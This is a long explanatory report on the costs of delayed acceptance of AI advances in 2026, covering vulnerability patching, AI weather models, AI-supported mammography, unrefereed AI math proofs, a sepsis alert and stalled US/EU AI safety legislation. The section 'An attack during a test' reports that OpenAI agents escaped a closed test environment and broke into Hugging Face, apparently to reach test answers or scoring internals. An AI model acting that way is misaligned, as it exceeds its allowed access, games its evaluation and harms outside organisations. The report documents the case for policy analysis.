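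The curl scan was a hard test for any new tool. Other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 corrections in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so Mythos Preview was looking for flaws they had missed. Stenberg acknowledged this and said the model might do better on other software. He also had only a single scan to go on, which somebody else had set up.

Later discoveries make the scan look less thorough than it did in May. Paganini (2026), in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*, reports that the project fixed 18 vulnerabilities in June, six of them found by Aisle. It fixed nine more in its next release and prepared fixes for another 22 for October, one of which it rated high severity, a rating it had given only twice since 2021. The total is 49 vulnerabilities in about five months, compared with 188 in the project's whole history up to early May. Some may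 have been in code written after the scan, but one had been there for 25 years. Stenberg was therefore right that the scan did not show that Mythos Preview was far ahead of other tools on curl, but the scan was not evidence that curl had few flaws left.

### More reports than patches

Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces the figures for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November.

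| Date | Flaws reported to maintainers | Known to be patched | Share patched | Not known to be patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | 1,499 |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 4,458 |

Between these dates Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. Although the share of flaws patched doubled, the number awaiting a patch tripled. Maintainers tend to deal with serious flaws first. The Decoder reported in May that they had patched 75 of 530 high- or critical-severity flaws, or 14%, and that fixing one took two weeks on average. If that average covers only completed fixes, it leaves out the flaws that are taking longest to fix.

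Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the reports, or 71%, so the low share does not mean that they ignored most of them. Many reports were recent, and some may have been wrong. Anthropic pays outside security firms to check its models' findings, but nearly two-thirds of the flaws it reported had gone to maintainers without that check, in some cases at the maintainers' request.

The firms' results also partly resolve the doubt about validation. They had reviewed 6,376 findings by November and judged 94.2% of them genuine, whereas curl's team accepted one in five. The two rates measure different things, because the firms count a real bug as genuine even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainer considers it outside what the program is meant to protect against. The firms also prioritise findings that look serious, so their rate may not hold for the rest of the nearly 38,000 findings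 on Anthropic's list. Maintainers deciding what to fix would probably accept fewer than 94%, but far more than in the summer of 2025.

Anthropic also publishes a hash, a short code calculated from a flaw's details, for each flaw that it reports or plans to report. Once the details become public, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that Anthropic had recorded the same flaw earlier. Most of the flaws are still secret, so readers can check only a small part of the list this way.

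According to Anthropic, the main limit on how fast it can report flaws is the time people need to check them. It had not yet reported many flaws that its partners had confirmed, because it lacked the capacity. In a later statement on Project Glasswing, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding vulnerabilities towards fixing them and getting the patches installed. AI tools can often write patches too, but Stenberg found that these usually don't fix the flaw completely.

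### How ready organisations were

A patch protects only those who install it. The US telecoms company Verizon compiles a yearly report on data breaches, and its 2026 edition covers more than 13,000 organisations. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be used by attackers, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fix a flaw completely rose from 32 days to 43.

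Organisations also had 50% more critical flaws to patch, CPO Magazine reports. If their capacity had stayed the same, that increase alone would have cut the share they fixed from 38% to about 25%, close to the actual figure. They may therefore have fallen behind while working as hard as before. The researchers suggest much the same, and CyberScoop quotes them as saying that "there are often too many vulnerabilities and not enough time".

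Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw. For the first time in the report's 19 years, this was a more common way in than stolen login details. Verizon links the change to AI, saying that attackers use it to cut the time to exploit a known flaw from months to hours. The data cover November 2024 to October 2025, before the strongest models existed, so they show that organisations were already losing ground to attackers before Mythos Preview but are a poor guide to what newer models have done.

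Public bodies that support defenders were also short of capacity. Analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database add details such as severity to entries in the CVE catalogue, but in April 2026 they began to limit which new flaws they analyse in full. Organisations that rely on those details to decide what to patch first now have to find them elsewhere for more flaws.

On 22 June the heads of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies jointly warned that they expected the most advanced models to exceed what the industry was planning for. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) gives the timeline as "not years, it is months". It urges leaders to take actions that "are not new, but are now urgent": connect fewer systems to the outside world, patch faster, replace software that its makers no longer support, tighten control over who can log in to critical systems, and rehearse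 their response to a breach.

The agencies' warning came ten months after the DARPA final and eleven weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview. These intervals are upper limits on how long the agencies took to recognise the advances, since they may have accepted the evidence well before they could agree on a joint statement. The warning also came about three months before Anthropic's researchers reported on GLM-5.3, the open model that can build complete attacks.

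### What earlier acceptance would have changed

Suppose a company needs six months to decide on faster patching and put it in place. If it had accepted the evidence in August 2025, it would have been ready in February 2026, before Mythos Preview. If it had waited for Anthropic's announcement in April, it would have been ready in October, a month after GLM-5.3 arrived. Waiting for the Five Eyes warning would have delayed it until late December, about three months after GLM-5.3. On these assumptions, disbelief would have left the company exposed for one to three months to attackers with free tools of this strength.

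That calculation assumes that the company would have acted once it believed AI would make attackers faster, and the record of patching gives reason to doubt this. Telecompetitor, writing about an earlier Verizon report, cites a US government estimate that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of their critical flaws after patches became available. Mass attacks typically began to appear within five days. Organisations had known for years that attackers were faster than they were, even without AI. Believing that AI would widen the gap might have increased budgets, but organisations already had good reason to patch sooner.

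An organisation that is convinced of the danger and has the money to act may still have to wait for a supplier it has not yet identified. In 2026, staff from a large US power company asked Stenberg to help them update a copy of curl's code on their Windows machines after a scanner found known vulnerabilities in it. He could not, because thousands of Windows applications include their own copy of that code, and only the maker of the application that had installed this one could replace it safely. The company first had to work out which application that was.

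Software developers who accepted the advance earlier benefited more directly, because they could run the new tools on their own code. Curl did so from September 2025 and fixed hundreds of bugs before Mythos Preview appeared. Stenberg counts about a dozen of them, perhaps more, as genuine vulnerabilities. A project that started seven months later left similar flaws in its code during that time, where anyone with a similar tool could find them.

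Mozilla searched Firefox with Opus 4.6, a strong model at the time, but evidently left many flaws for a stronger model to find. Two versions later, Mythos Preview led it to 271 more vulnerabilities. The earlier search may still have saved Mozilla time in April, since its staff had already learned how to check such findings and turn them into patches. The published figures do not separate the effect of the better model from that of extra effort.

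People who can check a report and write a good patch were the scarcest resource in 2026, and they take time to recruit. If the companies that depend on open-source software had accepted in autumn 2025 that many more genuine reports were coming, they could have paid for more maintainers. Curl's experience suggests that most would not have. When the project stopped taking vulnerability reports in July 2026, it promised to keep supporting paying customers, which gave worried companies a reason to sign up, but none did. Stenberg concluded that companies using curl were not worried. They may also have reasoned that somebody else would pay, since a patch for curl is free to everyone. In that case, they would not have paid even if they had expected the increase in reports.

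### How little harm has followed so far

Few documented attacks can yet be attributed to AI that finds or exploits flaws. One was the spying campaign of 2025. In May 2026, Google reported that criminals had built an exploit with the help of AI. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face in July during a test. Nobody has shown that any of the three would have been stopped if the organisations under attack had taken advances in AI seriously sooner.

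Attackers rarely reveal their methods, and an exploit may carry no trace of the tool used to make it. Even where investigators find that attackers used AI, an organisation that leaves known flaws open for 43 days might have suffered the same breach from an attacker without it. Researchers could better estimate AI's effect by comparing organisations that patch equally fast before and after April 2026, and counting the breaches in the first few days after a patch was announced. If AI has made writing exploits much faster, those early breaches should have risen most. The next Verizon report should cover the first months after Mythos Preview, if Verizon keeps to the same calendar.

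The harm from bad AI reports is easier to document. In its worst week of mid-2025, curl received eight reports, which by Stenberg's estimates would have taken its small team between 12 and 96 hours. The maintainers had to put off real flaws while they dealt with false ones, so people who overstated what a chatbot could do also slowed the defence against attackers who later used AI well.

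## Benefits lost while science and medicine wait

Security teams lose ground when attackers take up AI first. Scientists and doctors rarely face an opponent, so what they lose by adopting a working tool late is mostly the good it would have done. A simple sum gives the size of the loss:

forgone benefit = *b* × *u* × *m* − *L*

Here *b* is the benefit each time someone uses the tool, *u* is the number of uses per month, *m* is the number of months of avoidable delay, and *L* is the value of what people learned by waiting, in the same units as *b*. A month counts as avoidable if the institution could have used the tool then with the staff and powers it had. *L* matters because institutions often spend those months on tests, which may reveal a fault that would have hurt people. The sum is easier to work out afterwards, since *b* usually comes from the trial that caused the delay.

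### Weather forecasts

A conventional forecast starts from the present state of the atmosphere and solves the equations of its motion on a supercomputer. An AI weather model starts from the same state but applies patterns learned from decades of past weather. Two papers showed in late 2022 how well this could work. *Pangu-Weather* (2022) came from the Chinese company Huawei, and *GraphCast* (2022) came a month later from Google DeepMind. GraphCast made a ten-day global forecast in under a minute. It was significantly more accurate on 90% of 1,380 measures than the best single-forecast systems then in operation.

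The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) released an experimental AI model in October 2023 and put it into operation alongside its physics-based model on 25 February 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% and a thousandfold cut in the energy needed for a forecast. In July it added an ensemble, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts that shows the range of weather to expect. The US agency NOAA put its own AI models into operation in December 2025. According to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), NOAA's AI ensemble extended forecast skill by 18 to 24 hours over the older ensemble in early results, and a hybrid of the two did better than either.

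After the GraphCast paper, ECMWF took 26 months to put an AI forecasting model into operation, and NOAA took 36. Disbelief can explain at most the first ten of ECMWF's months, because it had built a model by October 2023, and building it took some of that time. ECMWF spent the other 16 months improving and testing the model, including a phase in which it ran four times a day. NOAA's extra ten months are harder to attribute to a lack of evidence, since an AI model was already running in Europe. But NOAA had to adapt and test its own system, which it made by further training a Google DeepMind model.

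NOAA's National Hurricane Center (NHC) is the best place to measure the benefit, because it publishes its forecast errors every year. Its forecasters began using AI models in operations in late June 2025. The table, from *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), gives the average distance in nautical miles between storms' forecast and actual positions that season.

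| Region and lead time | Official NHC forecast | Google DeepMind model | NOAA's physics-based global model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 128.6 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 362.3 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 52.6 | 45.3 | 78.2 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 111.9 | 87.3 | 159.1 |

The DeepMind model's error was 18% smaller than the official forecast's at three days in the Atlantic and 22% smaller at five days in the eastern Pacific. The five-day comparisons use only 59 and 49 forecasts. NHC's forecasters could consult the AI models while they wrote the official forecast, so the official errors already reflect some of the benefit.

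Hurricane forecasts also have to predict wind speed, and the models were less impressive there than on track. Three days ahead in the Atlantic, the official forecast and the DeepMind model both had an average wind speed error of 14.6 knots. ECMWF's AI model was good on track in 2025 but worse on intensity than a simple estimate from past storms, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). It forecast storms that were much too weak. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the error to about a third in tests on the 2025 storms, though so far only for the single forecast, not the ensemble. A service that had relied on that model's wind speeds a year earlier might have told people to expect a mild storm. This belongs in *L*, and only a season of real storms or a careful test on past ones could have revealed the problem.

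The DeepMind model did better still in 2026. By 6 September its five-day track forecasts were up to 30% more accurate than the official ones. But its forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii that month, jumped from one run to the next. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track faster, even though its average error was larger. NHC deliberately gives up some accuracy for steadiness, because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that keeps changing.

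Hurricane Isaias hit the Florida panhandle in October. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, three days ahead, the DeepMind model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the physics-based ensembles predicted it at least a day too late. The analysis is preliminary, and it comes from a company whose founder, Wallace Hogsett, had led the introduction of AI models at NHC. Isaias was also the only Atlantic hurricane of the season, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), so the Atlantic evidence from 2026 is thin.

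In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett described 2024 and 2025 as years of learning and building trust. If so, disbelief could have delayed the use of AI models by about one hurricane season, 2023. The loss that season would have been smaller than recent results suggest, because forecasters could have had only the earlier generation of AI models. DeepMind's hurricane model had its first season in 2025. I estimate that testing accounts for most of the delay, and that the testing was worthwhile.

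### Breast screening

Women in Sweden have mammograms (breast X-rays) every 18 months to two years, and two radiologists normally read each set. The MASAI trial compared this double reading with AI-supported reading, randomly assigning 105,915 women to one or the other between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the software sorted the scans for reading by one radiologist or two and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

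*AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (Kohli, 2026) reports that AI-supported reading found 338 cancers, or 6.4 per 1,000 women, 29% more than the 262, or 5.0 per 1,000, found by double reading. It also cut the number of readings by 44%. Radiologists are scarce in many countries, so needing fewer readings matters even if the software finds no additional cancers.

Those results left open whether the software also missed cancers that a second radiologist would have caught. Such cancers usually come to light between screenings, when a woman notices a lump, and are called interval cancers. The trial counted them for up to two years after screening. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women against 93. With numbers this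 small, chance alone would often produce a gap of 11, so the trial is good evidence that AI-supported reading is not much worse and weak evidence that it is better. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

The two years of follow-up were unavoidable because interval cancers take that long to appear. Follow-up ended for the last women in the trial in December 2024. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the result 13 months later, on 31 January 2026. Collecting diagnoses, analysis and peer review took some of that time, so the avoidable delay was at most 13 months.

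This estimate assumes that Sweden screens about one million women a year, that every clinic would have switched to AI at once, and that the trial's results would hold everywhere. Under those assumptions, 13 months of delay caused the following losses.

| Benefit of AI-supported reading | Per 1,000 women | Per month | Over 13 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer interval cancers | 0.21 | 18 | 230 |
| More cancers found at screening | 1.4 | 120 | 1,500 |
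| Fewer readings by radiologists | 880 | 73,000 | 950,000 |

The bottom row is the most reliable, and it comes to about 19,000 hours of work if a radiologist reads 50 sets of scans an hour. The top row could be zero, for the reason just given.

The middle row is the hardest to interpret. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers than double reading, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings. Most of the other 65 would either have been found at a later screening, so the women gained an earlier diagnosis, or never have caused any trouble, so the women had treatment they did not need. The next round of screening should help to show how many were of each kind, because cancers found early would leave fewer to find then. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer) reports that the trial found fewer aggressive and advanced cancers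 between screenings, which suggests that some of the early diagnoses were valuable.

A country could have switched earlier still, in 2023, when the researchers published the interim result on workload. It would have saved radiologists about two million readings by January 2026, but it would not have known whether the software was missing cancers. If interval cancers had risen by a fifth instead of falling, a country with a million screenings a year would have had about 29 more each month. The follow-up ruled out such a rise.

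The Capital Region of Denmark brought AI into routine screening in November 2021, before any randomised trial had reported. England chose to run its own trial, EDITH, which the government announced in February 2025. It is to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites. Gommers and colleagues conclude only that health services may consider adopting AI-supported screening.

### Mathematics that nobody has time to check

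Hospitals and weather services could at least organise a test, but mathematicians had no way to test the 722 papers on 372 open problems that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026. The papers were written largely by an unreleased model. Peter Woit's blog post *Slopocalypse*, from Columbia University's mathematics department, says the company had given the model simple prompts on about 4,000 problems.

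OpenAI posted the papers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, without first submitting them to journals. The first checks therefore came from mathematicians who read what interested them and posted their findings online, rather than from referees chosen by an editor. Within days OpenAI had retracted or amended several papers. One mathematician found a favourite problem among those solved but could not follow the paper, and said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin", according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Woit complained that the collection was badly organised and that some proofs were wrong.

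If a careful referee needs 40 hours for such a paper and each paper needs two referees, refereeing the whole release would take about 58,000 hours, or 36 years of full-time work, from people who are mostly unpaid for it. Finding the proofs is cheap by comparison. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the computing cost for an earlier set of ten results at roughly $2,000 in all.

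Software can do part of the checking. The program Lean verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language, and OpenAI supplied Lean versions of all ten earlier results. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper, but this is much quicker than checking a long argument. Woit doubts that mathematicians can trust all the Lean proofs in the larger release.

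Smaller batches of proofs have gone through normal peer review. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that five leading journals had accepted articles built on proofs from the start-up Axiom Math. People wrote those articles, so referees could read them. Part of the difference is that Axiom Math explained its proofs before submission, while OpenAI left that work to readers.

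Journals in other fields were already under strain. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* (2026) reports that the editors of *Organization Science*, a management journal, examined 6,957 submissions over five years. Submissions had risen 42% since ChatGPT's release, while writing quality had fallen. More than 30% of reviews showed some AI use, and those reviews were harder to read and said less about the data. The program the editors used to detect AI-written text can make mistakes, but these would not affect the count of submissions.

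Disbelief causes little of this delay. Twenty-five leading mathematicians signed an open letter in September that accepted AI's success on major problems but objected to how companies were using it. They wrote that solving problems is only a means to understanding, and that rushed announcements leave no time to explain methods or credit earlier work (Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* quotes the letter at length). On their view, the benefit *b* of a correct proof that nobody understands is small, so faster acceptance by journals would recover little. Other mathematicians may value a true answer more, particularly if their own work depends on it. For them the delay is a real loss, and more referees, better-written papers and formal proofs would shorten it.

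### A sepsis alert that hospitals adopted too early

Hundreds of American hospitals adopted an AI model sold by Epic, a maker of patient-record software, before outsiders had properly tested it. The model estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can quickly become fatal, and alerts staff when the estimate is high.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested Epic's model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model gave the higher score to the patient with sepsis 63% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and Epic's own figure was 76 to 83%. The model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays, of which only 843 involved sepsis, and it missed another 1,709 sepsis cases.

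Doctors had already recognised sepsis in most of the patients it caught. Only 183 of the patients it flagged had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to look into 38 alerts to find one patient an alert could have helped. If each alert took five minutes, finding that patient would take about three hours. The time is justified if it saves a life, but nurses and doctors who receive 37 unhelpful alerts for each useful one may stop reading them.

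The health news site STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model, changing the data it uses and its definition of when sepsis begins. Epic also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before relying on it. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024), a later study at Michigan, suggested why the early version had looked better than it was. Its accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers counted only the scores from before doctors had begun treatment. The model was partly picking up the doctors' own suspicion of sepsis from the tests and drugs they had ordered.

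### When a trial is worth the wait

The Michigan check used records the hospital already had, so no patient went without anything while the researchers did it. Most tests do make patients wait for a possible benefit, and whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how likely the tool is to fail.

Suppose a hospital would use a tool for five years, and the tool would help 100 patients a month if it works and harm 100 a month if it does not. If the chance that it works is 75%, adopting it at once brings an expected gain of 50 patients a month, or 3,000 over the five years. If there is a six-month trial first and nobody uses the tool outside it, the hospital uses the tool for the remaining 54 months only if it works, and the expected gain is 75 × 54 = 4,050 patients. The trial is worth running, even though 600 patients would miss out on the benefit if the tool works. The table shows the longest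 trial that still does better than adopting the tool at once.

| Chance that the tool works | Nobody uses it during the trial | Half the patients use it during the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 months | 30 months |
| 90% | 7 months | 12 months |
| 95% | 3 months | 6 months |

The figures depend on the assumptions that the trial always gives the right answer and that a bad tool's harm equals a good tool's benefit. A sepsis alert that could do no harm beyond wasting time would justify a shorter trial, and a program that could miss cancers might justify a longer one.

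The right-hand column describes trials like MASAI, in which half the women had AI-supported reading from the start. Weather services can do even better by running a new model beside the old one, so that forecasters see both while they learn how far to trust the new one. Months in which nobody uses a tool or gathers evidence about it are wasted, whatever the chance that it works.

A second trial needs a stronger justification than the first, because the first has already made success more likely. England's trial could have one. English women have a mammogram every three years, so a cancer that the software misses has longer to grow before the next one, and the Swedish trial followed women for only two years.

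## When governments accept the advance and still do not act

In 2026 many officials in Washington and Brussels said publicly that AI had become much more capable and that this worried them. Yet by early December neither the US Congress nor the EU had adopted a new binding rule on how companies test or contain their strongest models. Unlike hospitals that wait for a trial because they do not yet know whether a tool works, these officials had already accepted the advance, which suggests that disbelief is not the main cause of policy delays.

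### The bill that followed Mythos Preview

Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, read in April that Anthropic thought its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for the public. During votes that day, she crossed the House floor to talk to Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI. The two quickly drafted a bill to require safety testing, according to a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express.

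They published a draft on 4 June, 58 days after Anthropic's announcement. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes its terms. Companies that had trained the most powerful models and earned more than $500 million a year would have to publish a safety plan and hire independent auditors every six months. Those that failed to comply could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day. For three years, states could not regulate how developers build models.

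The draft ran to 269 pages and also covered schools, cybersecurity and research funding. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains that a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors split it up. Eleven bills cleared the Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). That bill went to a different committee, and he hoped for a hearing in November.

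Trahan told The New York Times that few colleagues shared her urgency. Some wanted to leave a technically complicated subject until after the November midterm elections. Others were reluctant to restrict an industry that President Trump wanted to keep free of rules. Companies lobbied hard, and members argued over details. The sponsors also lost support among Democrats and safety advocates because of the freeze on state laws. Some members who wanted to wait may have doubted the technology, but the other obstacles would have remained even if everyone had believed Anthropic.

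### Doubts about the danger

Some leading Republicans did express disbelief. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and that House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could "self-police". Johnson thought fears that AI would wipe out humanity were overstated.

Both men accepted that AI was powerful. They argued that restricting it would hand the lead to China, which makes sense only if the lead is worth having. But they doubted a prediction of harm. That doubt is easier to defend when the harm is human extinction, because the evidence for it is much thinner than the evidence that models can hack. But the June draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a cyberattack, so a lawmaker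 could think Trump was right about extinction and still vote for the draft.

Some officials inside the government wanted to do more. After leaving the federal cybersecurity agency CISA in June, Michael Garcia described "a fear of getting ahead of the president" to Sanger and Volz in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*. He said technology executives had phoned Trump to complain about possible policies, which officials then changed or dropped. Garcia named no policy, so outsiders cannot check how often this happened.

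The administration preferred voluntary measures. On 2 June, eight weeks after the Mythos Preview announcement, Trump signed an order inviting companies to submit new models for a 30-day safety review. Sanger and Volz note that the order did not cover open-source models. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord. It relied largely on voluntary steps, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, published by WPXI. The companies thus accepted outside audits, which the June draft had also included, but without that draft's fines.

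Senators had begun their own talks. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who feared that AI was getting out of control, was a large part of the motive for a bill by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune. That was on 10 September. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz said he was frustrated and that the two parties had not agreed on the text.

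### An attack during a test

By then AI agents had carried out a real attack. Between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR investigated in August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Freedom Bunker (2026) says they were after the answers to the test, but METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably been responsible.

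Europe had a law on general-purpose AI, but The Indian Express reports that the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release in Europe. It was therefore unclear whether the law covered the attack. The European Commission also could not enforce its rules for developers until three weeks after the attack.

The exemption suits a law modelled on product safety. A manufacturer can break prototypes freely in its own workshop, and the public needs protection only when the product goes on sale. That reasoning fails if the prototype can leave the workshop by itself. Valérie Hayer, a member of the European Parliament, told reporters that the legislators who adopted the Act could not have imagined today's AI. If she is right, legislators in 2024 had little evidence of what they missed, and the exemption was not a case of late recognition.

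Officials had the evidence after July. On 4 September Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, met senior officials near Brussels to discuss AI. People briefed on the meeting said officials had since been asking whether stricter rules would do economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not follow. Later that month they were still hesitating because they had no answer.

The Commission was also short of staff, with only about 40 people in the AI safety unit of its AI Office. The Act provides for a scientific panel to advise on the strongest models, but the Commission appointed its 60 members only in June 2026, two years after the law's adoption and ten months after developers' duties began. Gabriele Mazzini, a lead author of the Act who resigned from the Commission in 2024, said that the aim was "to pass the law and think about implementation later". He left before most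 of the implementation work began, but these dates support his account.

### The leaders' meeting in Dublin

On 13 November the leaders of the EU's 27 countries held their first in-depth discussion of AI. Geoffrey Hinton briefed them on the dangers, and Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, on competitiveness. *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government* (Irish presidency of the Council of the EU, 2026) describes the format as one for open discussion and strategic reflection, so the meeting was unlikely to produce a law.

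Most of the concrete plans concerned investment. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) reports that von der Leyen spoke of about €30 billion for seven large computing centres and at least €500 billion for Europe's technological independence more broadly. On safety, António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, stressed supervision and international cooperation. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* says the leaders agreed to return to AI on 5 February 2027.

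The leaders, who control the budgets, may have recognised the advance later than von der Leyen did. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2025 speech in which she said that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and "now we expect this to happen already next year". The leaders' meeting came at least eleven months after that speech. But she did not speak for 27 governments, and the same paper found that European institutions had limited awareness of progress at the leading companies.

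### The states that passed laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for developers of the strongest models. California's law took effect in January 2026, 12 months after state senator Scott Wiener introduced it and 23 months after he introduced a stricter bill, which the governor vetoed. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, 22 months after legislators introduced it. Illinois had a law by September 2026, when Saxena reported that the FRONTIER Act would replace all three states' safety laws with federal rules.

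California and New York acted before Mythos Preview existed, on weaker evidence than Congress had in April 2026. In both states one party held the governorship and both chambers, so fewer people could block a bill. That advantage was not enough in Utah, where Republicans held all three. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed requiring safety plans and incident reports from large developers. His bill cleared a state House committee without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the state Senate.

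### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. An exit poll quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor for 56% of voters. Trump can still veto bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so they would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to join them.

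The winners also disagreed among themselves. AI does not belong to any existing House committee, so a dedicated one would help, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against the idea to protect their jurisdictions. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws survive. The change removes a main objection from Democrats but may lose her the support of Obernolte, who had not signed on by the end of the month.

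There are also legitimate reasons to go slowly. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* warns that a president with the power to shut down a model could use it against a company whose output he dislikes. Anthropic's draft bill addresses that concern by requiring the government to ask a federal judge, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The Trahan–Obernolte bill would instead let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order. People who agree about what AI can do may still spend months arguing over who should have this power.

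### Waiting for a shock

Some advocates accept that their proposals cannot pass yet and expect an AI disaster to change that. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht gives four reasons for thinking they are taking a substantial risk.

- The shock may never come in a useful form, because near misses rarely make headlines and jobs may disappear too gradually for any month to stand out.
- People may not know that AI was involved. A cyberattack looks much like any other until investigators have finished, and by then politicians have moved on, perhaps after tightening network security and leaving AI models alone.
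- The first event to catch public attention may concern a minor problem, such as a fake video that causes a stock-market panic, and bring in people with little interest in the larger ones.
- After the first shock, parties take positions and write laws, so a later and more relevant event may change less.

He compares this to France in the 1930s, which took German rearmament seriously and built the Maginot Line, but the German army went around it.

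The events of 2026 support part of this. The Hugging Face attack was close to a near miss. Baker Botts notes that the incidents disclosed by the leading companies had not caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. But the attack made headlines, and investigators identified the cause within days because OpenAI had the records and published its finding. An attack by criminals using a downloaded model might have taken months to trace.

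Leicht's worry that governments would address the wrong problem has held up better. Until September, according to Sanger and Volz, many lawmakers had noticed AI only because of public anger at data centres. Six days after the midterms, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that deals partly with data centres' effect on electricity bills. In the same month, a scandal about the head of Nvidia and a suspected Chinese agent strengthened a bipartisan push for tighter limits on chip exports. Both subjects matter, but neither measure would have made OpenAI contain its agents better.

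The natural reply is that these failures are a cost of earlier disbelief. If governments had taken AI seriously sooner, they would have had trained staff, working tests and finished drafts when a shock came. Leicht would agree with much of this, since he also wants more preparation, especially a better ability to establish when AI has contributed to a harm. The House members who formed an AI safety caucus in November plan a similar effort, with a group that would quickly assess the causes of an AI incident and inform Congress.

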